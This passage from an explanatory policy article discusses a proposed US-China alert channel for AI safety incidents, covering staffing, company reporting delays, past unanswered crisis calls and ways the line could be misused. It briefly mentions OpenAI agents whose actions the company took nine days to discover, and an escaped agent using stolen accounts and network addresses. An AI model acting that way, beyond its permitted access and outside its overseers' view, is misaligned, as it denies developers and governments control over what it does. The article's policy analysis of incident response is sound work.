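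It is also unclear who would answer the hotline. The Treasury has led on the US side, although other agencies investigate cyberattacks, and Huxiu writes that no Chinese official had clearly taken responsibility for it. Whoever is on duty has to understand a network log and be able to wake someone who can order a response. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, recommends named contacts, a shared classification of incidents and agreed emergency procedures. Sun argues that these don't require the two countries to trust each other first. A Chinese scholar cited in the newsletter aisafetychina would add joint or parallel exercises.

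The researcher Manoj Harjani points out in the same article by Lim and Kok that the plan leaves out companies. Developers hold most of the evidence, and a government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. In July OpenAI took nine days to learn what its agents had done. California's law, if it required a report at all, would then have given the company another 15 days to report to a state office. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would also allow 15 days, but its reports would at least go to the federal government.

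Chinese officials have often not taken American calls during crises. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Clinton could not reach President Jiang Zemin for about a week, although their governments had agreed on a direct line the year before. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Leaders may want to agree on a position among themselves before they speak, or may refuse the call to show anger.

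An unanswered call is therefore weak evidence of guilt. Suppose an innocent government fails to answer 60 per cent of such calls within an hour and a guilty one fails to answer 80 per cent. By Bayes' rule, an hour of silence multiplies the odds of guilt by only about 1.3. If regular tests and a permanent staff cut the innocent government's rate to 5 per cent, the same silence would multiply the odds by 16. But a technical fault could then be mistaken for an admission of guilt, so the line would need a backup, like the radio link that backed up the 1963 cable.

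Either side could also misuse the channel on purpose. A government could describe a deliberate attack as an escaped test to gain time, report a false danger so that its rival shuts down a useful model, or ask for technical details that reveal weaknesses. The best protection is to fill the first message with facts the other side can use without trusting the sender. If the message lists the network addresses and stolen accounts an agent is using, for example, the receiver can look for them in its own records and block them within minutes. A government behind a deliberate attack could send the same list, so it wouldn't prove that the incident was an accident, but it would reduce the damage while investigators looked for the cause.
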